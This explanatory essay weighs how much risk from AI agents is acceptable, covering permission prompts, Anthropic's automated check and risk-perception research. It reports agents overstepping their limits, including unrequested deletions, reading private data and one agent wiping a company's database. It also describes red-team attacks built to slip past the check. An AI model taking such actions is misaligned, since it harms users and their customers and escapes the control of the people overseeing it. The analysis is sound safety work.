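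The best results for approval prompts come from people outside the software industry. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 Americans supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were part of the assigned tasks and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was away. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94.1% of the rest, so most of them must have been reading the prompts.

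Their prompts were easier to judge than a developer's. Each described the action in plain words, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. A developer may see hundreds of harmless commands before a harmful one. Even so, 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

Another 35 participants first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the assistant was already working. Before the session, Yan had also asked everyone how the assistant should treat particular actions. Participants in this group approved 24 of the 56 prompts they received for unrequested actions to which they had earlier answered "never".

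A provider that looked only at the clicks would conclude that those people accepted the action, although their earlier answers suggested that they had ruled it out. Some may have changed their minds for good reason once they saw the details. For example, twelve dollars for travel insurance can seem more sensible on the day of the flight than it did in the abstract. Others may have approved out of momentum, and the provider can't distinguish the two groups by their clicks. Participants also reported feeling in control under all the designs that Yan tested, including the one that let the most unrequested actions through, so a provider can't rely on complaints to learn that its prompts aren't working.

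### "As safe or safer than an average user"

Anthropic tested whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts" and concluded that it was. On 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had set another default kept it unless they agreed to switch, and organisations on its Enterprise plan still had to opt in. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would get the same default the following week.

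The argument for this change rests on how users behave, not on what risks they accept, and it has considerable merit. A company has to choose some default, and one that works only for attentive users will fail most of the others. According to the testers' figures, users let through 86% of clearly dangerous commands, while the automated check let through 11%. At those rates, the check would let through more dangerous commands than users do only if the agent attempted about eight times as many. For the many people who had already switched prompts off, almost any competent check is an improvement.

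Careful users may gain less from auto mode, or even be worse off. In its earlier account, Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and says it designed the mode for people who would otherwise skip permissions and for tasks that don't justify the effort of approval. Anthropic tested the version it had then on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

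In most of the misses the company examined, the model had recognised the danger but misread what the user had agreed to. It might take a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history, or treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Inferring too much from a click on "approve" is the same mistake. A careful user can judge what they agreed to better than the model can, because they know what they meant. But they have little advantage on obvious dangers, since only 6 of the 143 testers who refused a command caught one that the check had allowed.

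Outside tests also found that some risk remains. The check missed 12% of the synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed to get past it, and still missed 7% after a round of improvements. Yan cites an independent stress test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous. The August post still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

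A bigger weakness of the standard is that the provider is partly responsible for the average user's carelessness. Claude Code asked developers to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often about commands that were hard to interpret. If the company had designed worse prompts, users would have caught fewer dangerous commands and the same automated check would have passed more easily. Outperforming careless users can justify replacing ineffective prompts with the check, but it can't show that the 11% the check still misses is low enough, because a check that missed 40% would also have passed.

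The provider also can't claim that users consented to whatever gets through. Under auto mode, the agent takes most actions without asking the user, so there is no click to interpret as consent. Users who have never opened the settings may not know that they had a choice.

Besides the old prompts, auto mode could be compared with a design that keeps the automated check and also asks the user about irreversible actions, describing each one in plain words. The small firm's assistant, which takes 200 actions a day, 0.8% of them irreversible, would then ask fewer than two questions a day. Fewer prompts might not be enough on their own, since the testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. But Yan's participants, who read plain descriptions, did much better. Anthropic's post reports no comparison with a design of this kind.

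## What do people say makes a risk acceptable?

Researchers can ask people which risks they accept, instead of guessing from accident records or approval clicks why people behaved as they did. Researchers call the preferences people state in their answers expressed preferences. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues used expressed preferences to re-examine Starr's claims about benefit and voluntariness, the extent to which people exposed to a risk chose to take it on.

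### How many times safer?

The 76 participants in the original study were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, in Oregon, and members' husbands. They considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe how that study worked and repeat it with nearly the same wording.

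One group of participants ranked the 30 items considering only the risk of dying. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. Another group scored benefits in the same way and ignored the risks.

Everyone then judged whether the present risk of each item was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. The instructions called a risk acceptable if extra safety wasn't worth the cost of restricting or changing the activity. People who thought an item too risky stated how many times safer it would have to be. Their answer became an adjustment factor: 4 for "four times safer", 1 for "acceptable", and ¼ for something that could be four times riskier. The researchers took the geometric mean of these factors, which a few huge answers distort less than an ordinary average, and calculated

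acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ adjustment factor.

In Fox-Glassman and Weber's version, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50. The people who had scored risks gave motor vehicles an adjustment factor of 7.9, so the acceptable risk was 50 ÷ 7.9 = 6.3. Pesticides had a perceived risk of 31 and a factor of about 0.7, so the acceptable risk was 44.5, higher than the present level.

These scores aren't probabilities, so a regulator can't use the 6.3 to decide how many road deaths to allow. It is also strangely low. Food colouring had one of the lowest risk scores, at 17, so people would supposedly accept cars only once they were much safer than food colouring is now. The adjustment factor is easier to use, because a regulator could divide a known accident rate by it. But that makes sense only if the people who supplied the factor roughly knew the current rate.

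In the 1978 study, half of the judgements were that an item should be safer, 40% that its risk was acceptable and 10% that it could be riskier. Acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, but only weakly. The correlation was 0.42 among people who had scored risks and 0.31 among those who had scored benefits. Even at the higher correlation, benefit accounted for only about 18% of the variation in acceptable risk between items. This supports Starr's general idea that people tolerate more danger from more useful things, but the relationship is far too weak to support his cube law.

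### Dread and the unknown

Participants also rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Three covered whether the people exposed took on the risk voluntarily, how precisely they knew the risk, and whether they could avoid death or serious injury by skill or diligence. Another three covered how well science understood the risk, whether it was new, and whether death would come at once or later. The last three covered whether the risk killed people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people felt a gut dread of it, and how likely an accident was to be fatal.

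In 2013, participants on average rated nuclear power as mostly involuntary (5.1 on a scale where 7 means fully involuntary) and hard to control (2.2 on a scale where 7 means controllable). They rated skiing as voluntary (1.6) and fairly controllable (5.1). Participants rated cars and airliners as more voluntary than involuntary, although Starr had put both on his involuntary curve.

Many of the nine features often occur together, so the researchers used factor analysis to look for a simpler pattern. They averaged everyone's ratings into a table with a row for each of the 30 items and a column for each of the nine scales. From the correlations between the columns, they found the weighted sum of the nine scales that captured the most variation among the items. They then found a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captured the most of the remaining variation. Each weighted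 sum is called a factor, and its correlation with a scale is called a loading.

The table gives the loadings from both studies. Signs are reversed for scales that originally ran in the opposite direction, so a positive number always means that items high on the factor tend to have the feature named in the row.

| Feature | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
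|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

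The sum of a factor's squared loadings shows how much of the variation the factor captures. For unknown risk in 2013, the sum is 4.23 out of a possible 9, or 47%. Dread risk captured another 37%. In 1978 the split was less even, at 59% for unknown risk and 21% for dread risk.

Researchers choose the factors' names after seeing the loadings. The 1978 paper called them "technological risk" and "severity", and the names "unknown" and "dread" came into use later. The characteristics that make up each factor also vary between studies. Lack of control belonged mostly to unknown risk in 1978 but to dread risk in 2013, and involuntariness, which had belonged to one factor, was split evenly between the two. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples were too small for a numerical comparison. Still, their dread factor resembles the one in Slovic's later work, including a much-cited 1987 paper, where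 dread already included lack of control. Anyone who reports that people "dread" a technology therefore needs to state which version of dread they measured.

The factors predict some attitudes. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher an item scored on dread risk, the riskier ordinary people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they wanted. Experts' ratings were much less related to either factor and mostly followed the expected number of deaths a year. Ordinary people could also estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked to. But when judging "risk" they also considered other things, such as the chance of a catastrophe and the threat to future generations, so they could agree with an expert on the death toll and still disagree about the risk.

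Slovic and colleagues don't think there is one correct map of these attitudes. They cite work by Johnson and Tversky, who asked people directly how similar pairs of hazards were. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the scales were very different from theirs. The two factors summarise ratings on scales that researchers chose, and people may make other comparisons when they think about a hazard.

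### The 2013 replication

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited participants in August 2013 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. After they removed eight people who clearly hadn't read the instructions, 75 Americans remained. The rankings of the 30 items had barely changed since 1978. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks, where 1 means an identical order.

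Judgements about acceptability changed much more. In 25.8% of judgements, participants said an item should be safer, down from 50%, and in 66.4% they said its risk was acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason is that many of the risks had fallen. For example, the American firearm death rate dropped from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. They also point out that the League's members were a liberal, environmentally minded group who may have had stricter standards than most people.

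Acceptable risk no longer rose with benefit. The correlations between the two were slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero. People also did not want the biggest reductions for the risks they thought greatest. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, 77, but their adjustment factor was about 1, which would mean that people found the present danger acceptable. Skiing had a perceived risk of only 29 but an adjustment factor of 12.1 among the people who had scored risks.

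The skiing figure is hard to believe. If half of that group had found skiing acceptable, the other half would have had to want it about 146 times safer on average, since the square root of 146 is 12.1. Police work had a similarly high factor, and the 7.9 for motor vehicles may have the same problem. Perhaps some people misunderstood the question, or something went wrong with the data. Either would weaken the apparent link between acceptable risk and benefit, so not finding that link in 2013 is poor evidence that the 1978 result was wrong.

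People also disagreed most about how much safer or riskier each item should be, which is the number that matters most for setting a limit. Fox-Glassman and Weber measured agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It was 0.50 for benefits and 0.37 for risks, but only 0.28 and 0.21 for these adjustments. In 1978, agreement about the adjustments had been 0.50, among people who had more in common.

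An average can hide such disagreement. If half of a group wants something ten times safer and the other half would let it be ten times riskier, the geometric mean is 1, or "acceptable", although nobody chose that answer. Slovic and colleagues describe a study by Tiemann and Tiemann that looked at individuals and found several distinct outlooks. Some people weighed risks and benefits separately, while others tended to see anything beneficial as safe and anything dangerous as useless.

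### Choice, control or catastrophe?

Starr thought that people demand more safety from risks they haven't chosen. This is hard to test with surveys because involuntary risks usually have other unpopular features too. In the 2013 ratings, involuntariness and lack of control were correlated at 0.80, so they shared 64% of their variation (0.80 squared), and only the remaining 36% could help to separate their effects.

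Fox-Glassman and Weber tried to separate the effects of these features with a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Each one-point step towards involuntary added 10.2 points to perceived risk, which fits Starr's idea. But each step towards more control added 14.7 points, the opposite of what most people would expect.

Two items show how this can happen. Commercial aviation and handguns had nearly the same ratings for voluntariness, dread and chance of death. Handguns scored much higher on control, 4.9 against 2.7, and on perceived risk, 77 against 34. Control is unlikely to be the reason handguns seem more dangerous. With nine features and only 30 items, a few unusual items can produce a result like this. The estimate for voluntariness comes from the same regression, so it could be distorted too.

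Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explained Starr's pattern differently. According to *Facts and Fears* (2009), an unsigned blog summary of their 1980 chapter, they argued that many involuntary hazards, such as nuclear power, could also kill large numbers of people at once. People might demand strict standards because of that danger, and involuntariness might only appear to matter because the two often occur together.

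Some of the 2013 ratings fit this explanation. X-rays, vaccinations, antibiotics and food preservatives were among the items people rated as less voluntary, but people didn't consider them catastrophic, and their perceived risks were only 17 to 20. People rated commercial and private flying as more voluntary but far more catastrophic, and gave them perceived risks of 34 and 37. Smoking doesn't fit. People rated it as highly voluntary and not at all catastrophic, yet gave it a perceived risk of 56, presumably because they knew how many smokers it kills.

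A larger set of hazards allows a better test. In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed a survey from 1978 and 1979 in which 175 people rated 90 hazards. They left out six, including terrorism and warfare, and used the average ratings of the other 84. They estimated how dread and perceived risk each depended on expected deaths, two kinds of benefit, and six features of the hazard, including voluntariness.

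When involuntariness was considered on its own, a hazard one standard deviation less voluntary than another tended to have a dread rating 0.39 standard deviations higher (a standardised coefficient of 0.39). Once the other variables were included, the coefficient fell to −0.03 for dread and −0.01 for perceived risk, both indistinguishable from zero. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that voluntariness may stand in for other things, such as whether people enjoy the activity or whether those who bear the risk also get the benefit.

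Catastrophic potential raised dread, with a coefficient of 0.21 in Gregory and Mendelsohn's shorter model, but if anything it lowered perceived risk. They explain the lower perceived risk by noting that smoking and drinking, which ranked near the top of the perceived-risk scale, kill people one at a time. Expected deaths raised perceived risk but had almost no effect on dread. A safety improvement that prevents many deaths might therefore make people rate a technology as less risky without making them dread it any less.

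The threat to future generations influenced both ratings most. Personal enjoyment lowered both, and economic benefit lowered them to a smaller extent, even though the questions were about danger. Gregory and Mendelsohn conclude that people give something closer to a net rating, with part of the benefit already subtracted. An analyst who treated such a rating as the risk alone and then weighed it against the benefit would count some of the benefit twice.

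Their results are stronger evidence against Starr than the 2013 regression is for him. They had almost three times as many items, accounted for deaths and benefits, and got similar results from a repeat survey in 1987. But they left out control, on the grounds that a risk manager can't do much about it. An AI agent's provider can give users more control by adding a delay before deletions or a way to undo them. They also didn't study adjustment factors. Someone could rate two hazards as equally risky and equally dreadful and still want the involuntary one made safer.

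A more direct test would change one feature at a time. Researchers could describe the same accident, with the same probability and losses, but tell half the participants that the victim had chosen the risk and the other half that someone else had imposed it. Any difference in how much safety the two groups wanted would then come from whether the victim had chosen the risk.

The number of victims doesn't fully explain public reactions either. Slovic and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths and was likely to cause few or none later, but did great harm to the nuclear industry. They suggest that an accident has a large effect when people take it as a sign of future trouble, particularly with a technology they think nobody fully understands. The PocketOS deletion hurt one small company and its customers, but other firms also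 learned from it that a coding agent could do the same to them.

### How wording changes the answers

Researchers can use a number from a public survey only if people would give roughly the same number when asked in a slightly different way, and in many cases they don't. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people estimated how deadly various illnesses were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die, and their average answer was 393. Another group was told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, or only 6 in 100,000. Both groups were estimating the same death rate, but the first group's answer was more than 60 times the second group's.

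How people judge a risk also depends on the period they consider. A driver has a fatal accident about once in 3.5 million trips, so wearing a seat belt on any one trip hardly seems worth the trouble. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of death is about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favourably than people who considered a single trip.

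The same thing could easily happen with agents. The small firm's owner might accept an error in 1 of every 1,000 irreversible actions but think a one-in-three chance of an error each year far too high, without realising that both figures describe the same assistant. A provider that wanted a lenient limit would have a reason to ask people about the risk per action rather than per year.

News coverage can distort the answers in another way. *Facts vs. Fears* describes a study whose participants thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two newspapers the researchers examined had published more than three times as many articles about deaths from accidents as about deaths from disease. The researchers couldn't tell whether the newspapers had shaped readers' beliefs or catered to them. An agent that deletes a database in nine seconds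 is more likely to make the news than one that sends a payment reminder to the wrong customer, so people surveyed just after a deletion could think such disasters are more common than they are.

People also tend to think that accidents happen to others. Most drivers in the studies that Slovic and colleagues cite considered themselves better than average. Answers on the control scale, which asks whether a person can avoid harm by skill or diligence, may therefore reflect confidence more than actual control. The same seems true of Yan's participants, who felt in control whichever design they used.

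### Asking about agents

Most of the software practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study would allow an agent more where its mistakes couldn't spread far, which partly fits the psychologists' findings. But a yes-or-no answer about granting a permission doesn't show how much safer an agent would have to be before someone who had refused would change their mind.

In a version of the 1978 survey, people could rate particular actions by an agent, such as sending a reminder, paying an invoice or deleting an archive. The scales would need new wording, because they refer to death and serious injury. Ratings would probably vary widely between actions. A wrong reminder affects one customer and is soon noticed, while a subtle error in a firm's accounts might go unnoticed until the tax return. A fault in a model that a million firms use would be closer to a catastrophe, even if each firm's loss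 were small.

Commercial aviation may be the closest of the 30 items to the user's situation. Passengers choose to fly but can do little to prevent a crash, and the 2013 participants rated flying as fairly voluntary and hard to control. The owner of the small firm similarly chooses the assistant but can't supervise 200 actions a day. Unlike a passenger, however, the owner can restrict the assistant's permissions in advance, so control would depend partly on the settings and on whether the owner understood them.

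The firm's customers would rate the same assistant differently, because they didn't choose it and can't change its settings. Suppose the owner thinks it should be twice as safe and a customer thinks it should be 50 times as safe. The geometric mean of their answers is 10, which is five times stricter than the owner wants and five times laxer than the customer wants. A survey that recruited only users would miss the customer's answer and give a result of 2.

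## Should choice, control and dread change the limit?

A customer may want the assistant to be 50 times safer because they never chose it, can't stop it and perhaps are frightened by the thought of software moving money around. Whoever sets the limit has to decide which of these reasons should count, because extra safety has drawbacks, such as a slower assistant, more interruptions or higher fees.

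An accident is less likely if people can step in to prevent it, and does more damage if nobody can undo it. An analyst who has already included both effects in the risk estimate shouldn't also adjust the limit for them, because that would count them twice. Choice, control and dread should change the limit only if they still matter after the probabilities and the damage have been estimated correctly.

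### Reasons to look beyond the losses

In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, the philosopher Wolff describes British spending on rail safety that looked absurd by the usual cost-benefit arithmetic. Regulators valued preventing one death at about £1 million. The railways had spent about £585 million on equipment to stop trains from colliding after passing a red signal, or £5 million to £20 million per life saved. About six passengers a year were dying in rail accidents, compared with about 3,500 people on the roads. Spending the same money on road safety could perhaps have saved ten times as many lives.

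Critics call such spending irrational, but Wolff replies that this follows only if the sole aim of safety policy is to save lives. Fear is also a harm, and it can spoil more days than the accident people fear. Wolff doubts that better information would reduce the fear when the public distrusts nearly everyone who could supply it. The cheapest way to calm people might be an almost useless safety device. He argues that governments can't dismiss such devices until they have decided what safety policy is for, though he doesn't say they should buy them.

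Choice has a different kind of value because it lets people weigh a risk against their own plans. Even the legal scholar Cross, who thinks regulators defer far too much to public fears, accepts this in *The Subtle Vices Behind Environmental Values*. Choice also tends to put the risk and the benefit on the same person. People don't have to be good at probability for their choice to count. Doctors, for example, ask for patients' consent without first checking whether they have that skill.

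Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, argues that emotions help people perceive what they value, as when someone feels anger at being treated with too little respect. A renter might be angry that a car rental firm had risked their booking, even if it wasn't lost. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replies that cultural differences in what people fear result from limited information and reasoning. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answer that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular views as errors. Kahan's argument is a good reason to ask the renter what the complaint is. But the strength of the renter's anger doesn't show how high the risk of losing another booking can get before someone should stop the agent.

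Accidents can also do damage far beyond their victims. After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators tightened their rules and operators around the world ran their reactors less. Wolff describes a British case in which four people died when a train derailed at Hatfield. The speed restrictions that followed disrupted services so much that many passengers drove instead, which by one estimate may have led to five extra road deaths in the first month. An analyst should count such wider damage, but much of it at Hatfield came from the cautious response. A more measured response might therefore have saved more lives than a stricter limit on derailments.

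### Voluntary, or cheap to avoid?

*The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) argues that "voluntary" and "involuntary" are too crude to guide policy. Many smokers try to quit and can't, even though smoking seems voluntary. People also have some choice about where to live, so their exposure to air pollution isn't entirely involuntary. Sunstein would ask instead whether people know about the risk and how hard it would be for them to avoid it. He thinks people call a risk involuntary mostly when they don't know about it or can't easily escape it.

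People also disagree about whether a given risk is voluntary. Cross cites a study of emissions from a smelter in which 92% of risk-averse people called the risk involuntary, while 64% of more risk-tolerant people called it voluntary. A regulator who set a stricter limit for "involuntary" risks would have to decide whose description to use.

Sunstein's two questions work well for agents. The renters at the PocketOS counters didn't know about the agent, and could have avoided it only by investigating every rental firm's software supplier. But the questions don't cover whether people should have to protect themselves from a risk taken for someone else's benefit. Suppose a gym warns its members that other members' agents may cancel their bookings, and that anyone can prevent this by texting a confirmation each morning. The members know about the risk and can easily avoid it, but they can still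 object to the daily chore.

Sunstein allows for this objection in *Bad Deaths* (1997), where he singles out deaths that place heavy burdens on others, deaths that follow unusual suffering and deaths that fall unfairly on some groups. The first and third concern who bears a risk and who benefits from it, which a regulator can examine without deciding whether the risk was "voluntary".

Cross also objects that refusing a risk can itself hurt people. When residents of Boulder, Colorado, feared that overhead power lines might cause cancer, they demanded that the city bury the lines. The city offered to let them form a special district and pay for the work themselves, but they declined. Cross concludes that people find no risk acceptable as long as someone else pays to remove it.

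This is a good argument against giving everyone a veto, but lack of choice can still carry some weight. Cross himself accepts stricter rules for risks that are essentially involuntary and can be reduced without creating much danger elsewhere. Agents often pose risks of this kind. For example, Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions protects thousands of strangers and is only a small inconvenience to its customers.

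### Dread and the duller risks

Dread is harder to defend as a reason to change the limit, partly because, as Sunstein points out, saying that people dread a risk may just be another way of saying that they fear it. If so, dread can't explain the fear. Margolis, in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, compares explaining fear by dread to saying that some marriages last because the couple have a happy home.

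Sunstein suggests a narrower meaning of dread, the fear of deaths that involve a lot of suffering. British regulators similarly double the value of preventing a death if the cause is cancer. With agents, a comparable case might be a leak of someone's medical records, which can be much worse to live through than an equivalent loss of money. But then the harm itself is greater, so the analyst can count it as damage without a separate allowance for dread.

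Cross also objects that letting dread guide decisions about risk is unfair, because money and attention go to the risks that frighten people with political influence, and others may face more danger as a result. Public concern about DDT, a long-lasting pesticide with low immediate toxicity, led farmers to use substitutes that broke down faster but were more poisonous to handle. Cross cites evidence that deaths among farmworkers then rose sharply. He contrasts this with the removal of lead from petrol, which he says was driven more by science than by public fear and helped the urban poor most.

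Defenders of giving dreaded harms extra weight can reply that officials listened to the wrong people, and might have chosen differently if they had given farmworkers' fears equal weight. Counting deaths doesn't guarantee fairness either, since the policy with the fewest deaths might still put most of them on one group. Cross's article is a polemic, so its examples can't show how often public fear shifts risk onto the poor. But the objection to extra weight doesn't depend on how often that happens, because with a fixed budget, any extra weight for dreaded harms takes protection from people who face other harms. Cross also cites a survey in which people were especially worried about pesticides, yet 71% preferred whichever regulation would save the most lives.

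Suppose a provider can afford only one of two safeguards. The first would prevent ten database deletions a year that cost $20,000 each, or $200,000 in total. The second would prevent 5,000 billing errors a year of $100 each, or $500,000 in total, most of which customers never notice. If the provider counts each dollar lost to deletions as more than $2.50 because people dread them, it will choose the first safeguard, and customers will lose $500,000 to billing errors so that others can avoid losing $200,000. The provider should count harms such as ruined weekends and lost trust if the $20,000 leaves them out, but people's dread of deletions doesn't justify ignoring the overcharged customers.

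### Margolis on experts and the public

Margolis thinks people often become worried about something first, and only then describe it as involuntary, uncontrollable or unfamiliar. This would reverse the usual explanation of why the public disagrees with experts, which is that the public also cares about things like choice and control. He points out that a list of 19 features said to increase public concern includes trust, media attention and effects on children, but not the expected number of deaths. Yet when he asks people why something worries them, they first say that it is dangerous.

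His own explanation is that people tend to notice only one side of a choice. He describes a danger or a benefit that people have in mind as "on-screen", and one they overlook as "off-screen":

| | Benefit on-screen | Benefit off-screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger on-screen** | People weigh one against the other | "Better safe than sorry" |
| **Danger off-screen** | "Waste not, want not" | People pay little attention |

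Experts regularly deal with both the dangers and the benefits of a choice, so they are more likely to weigh one against the other. The public may see only the danger of nuclear waste, or only the convenience of driving without a seat belt. Margolis predicts that public opinion will change quickly when people notice the side they had missed. Sunstein recounts one of Margolis's cases, in which parents in New York demanded that asbestos be removed from schools, although experts thought the risk was small. When the work closed schools for weeks, the parents turned against it.

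The case fits the theory, but it also fits others. Parents who cared a lot about choice and control might still have decided that several weeks without school was too much to accept. Cross would add that they changed their minds when the burden fell on them. Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that expected deaths raised perceived risk, so the missing item on Margolis's list is less of a puzzle than he suggests. Even if he is right about where the worry comes from, people can find a good reason for it later. For example, a customer might feel uneasy about an agent and only later notice, correctly, that nobody had asked for their consent.

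Margolis's account does suggest a better way to ask people how safe agents should be. A firm's owner sees the time an assistant saves every day but seldom sees what could go wrong, while a customer with a wrong bill sees only the mistake. A researcher could tell the owner how the assistant's errors harm customers, and tell the customer how much a stricter limit would raise prices, before asking each how safe the assistant should be. If their answers moved closer together, part of the disagreement came from what each had overlooked. Any remaining gap would be better evidence that their values differ.

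### Choosing an agent, controlling it and sharing its faults

The owner of the small firm who lets an assistant pay bills has chosen a policy under which it makes payments up to some amount and sometimes gets them wrong, but hasn't chosen any particular error, such as paying the plumber twice. If the owner knows roughly how often errors happen and how much they could lose, and still wants the assistant, there is little reason to impose a stricter limit for their own protection. If they don't know, the first remedy is to tell them. Their choice covers only the policy as it stood. If the provider later lets the assistant change suppliers' bank details, it creates a risk the owner never considered.

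Once the assistant is running, the owner has delegated most of the control, which need not be a problem. Margolis asks how many people would be frightened of having a chauffeur because they no longer controlled the car. But a feeling of control shouldn't loosen the limit, because control matters to the extent that it prevents harm. A stop button would have been little use against the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. If users stop one in ten harmful payments in time, the error rate falls by 10%, and the estimate should already include that. Control also lets a firm with little in the bank set a lower spending cap than a richer firm would. That is a good reason to offer the setting, but it doesn't justify changing the limit.

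Scale raises a more serious problem. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993) compares several risks to a group of 1,000 people, all with an expected toll of one death. One risk gives each person a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, while another carries a 1-in-1,000 chance that all 1,000 die together. If people care only about their own chance of survival, they should pay the same to remove either risk.

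Linnerooth-Buyer distinguishes two reasons for fearing the second risk more. People may object to large numbers of deaths, which seems to mean valuing a life more when others are lost with it. Or they may object to a single event deciding everyone's fate, with no one able to influence their own. She thinks the second objection may be easier to defend ethically, although people often call it irrational.

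A simpler reason to worry about shared faults in agents is that several losses at once can do more damage than the same losses spread out. Suppose a supplier has 30 business customers who pay weekly through AI assistants, and each payment has a 1% chance of failing. The supplier can cope with four missed payments in a week, but five would leave it unable to pay its staff. If the failures are independent, the chance of five or more in a week is about 1 in 86,000. If all the assistants share a model and fail together, the chance is 1 in 100, even though the average number of missed payments is 0.3 a week in both cases.

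### Three uses compared

Choice, control and dread apply differently to an agent that sorts its user's files, one that pays a firm's suppliers, and one that changes a live service that strangers depend on.

| Use and person affected | Choice | Control | Reversibility | Scale of one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sorting files:** user | Chose the agent, but may not know it can delete | High if the agent works on a copy | Easy to undo moves; deletions need a backup | Usually one person's files |
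| **Sorting files:** someone whose documents are among them | None | None | Depends on the user's backup | Usually a few people |
| **Paying suppliers:** firm | Chose the agent and can know the most it could lose | Can set a cap and a list of payees | A known supplier will often return a double payment; a stranger may not | Up to the cap |
| **Paying suppliers:** unpaid supplier | Chose the customer, not the agent | Can chase a late payment | The money can arrive later, but a missed payday has already hurt staff | Many customers at once if they share a model |
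| **Changing a live service:** firm that runs it | Chose the agent | Can test changes on a copy and delay deletions | Easy to restore old code; lost data needs a separate backup | The whole business |
| **Changing a live service:** its customers | None, and may not know about the agent | Almost none | Data may return, but lost time won't | Everyone who uses the service |

Users who let an agent sort their files mostly need better information and design. They should know whether the agent can delete files, and deleted files should go to a bin that keeps them for, say, 30 days. The law professor who lost a year of lecture notes would then have lost only a few minutes. The error rate doesn't need to be very low if files can be recovered this way, but permanent deletion calls for a much stricter limit, even if the user feels relaxed about it. Other people's documents are a further reason for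 care, and the simplest way to protect them is to keep the agent out of folders that contain them.

For payments, the firm and its suppliers need different protection. If the firm caps payments at $500 a day and checks its account every five working days, it can lose at most $2,500 between checks, and its owner can sensibly accept that risk for the time saved. The cap doesn't protect a supplier, which is harmed when money doesn't arrive. Occasional late payments are ordinary in business, so they don't justify a much stricter limit on each payment. A fault that stops payments from many customers would justify one, and only the provider can see that risk across all the firms that use its model. The provider could release a new version to a few firms first, to catch a fault before it reaches most of a supplier's customers.

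The live service needs the strictest limit. Its customers didn't choose the agent, can't stop it and may get none of the savings. A single command can also affect all of them before anyone notices. The limit should still depend on what the agent can do. If the agent can change only a test copy, or if deletions are delayed by 48 hours and backups are stored elsewhere, the firm can tolerate more mistakes because most won't reach customers.

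Irreversible damage and shared faults therefore justify a lower permitted probability of error, and an analyst can calculate how much lower from the extra losses they cause. Dread and a feeling of helplessness call for an explanation, a delay or an undo button, which can also make people safer. Lack of choice justifies a stricter limit when people can't easily avoid the risk and someone else gets the benefit, but no one has shown how much stricter, and Starr's factor of 1,000 is no guide. At the least, a firm shouldn't treat its own savings as compensation for customers who receive none of them. If an assistant saves the firm $10,000 a year and costs its customers $2,000, the net gain is $8,000, but the customers are still $2,000 worse off.

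## How have other fields put a number on acceptable risk?

Regulators of factories, reactors, food and cars have had to set limits without knowing how much stricter to be for people who never chose the risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees dangers from work, made its limit for the public ten times stricter than its limit for workers. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, and at 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". Starr's factor of 1,000 would have put the public's limit at 1 in a million, a level at which HSE usually stops asking for more safety.

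### Three bands and a duty

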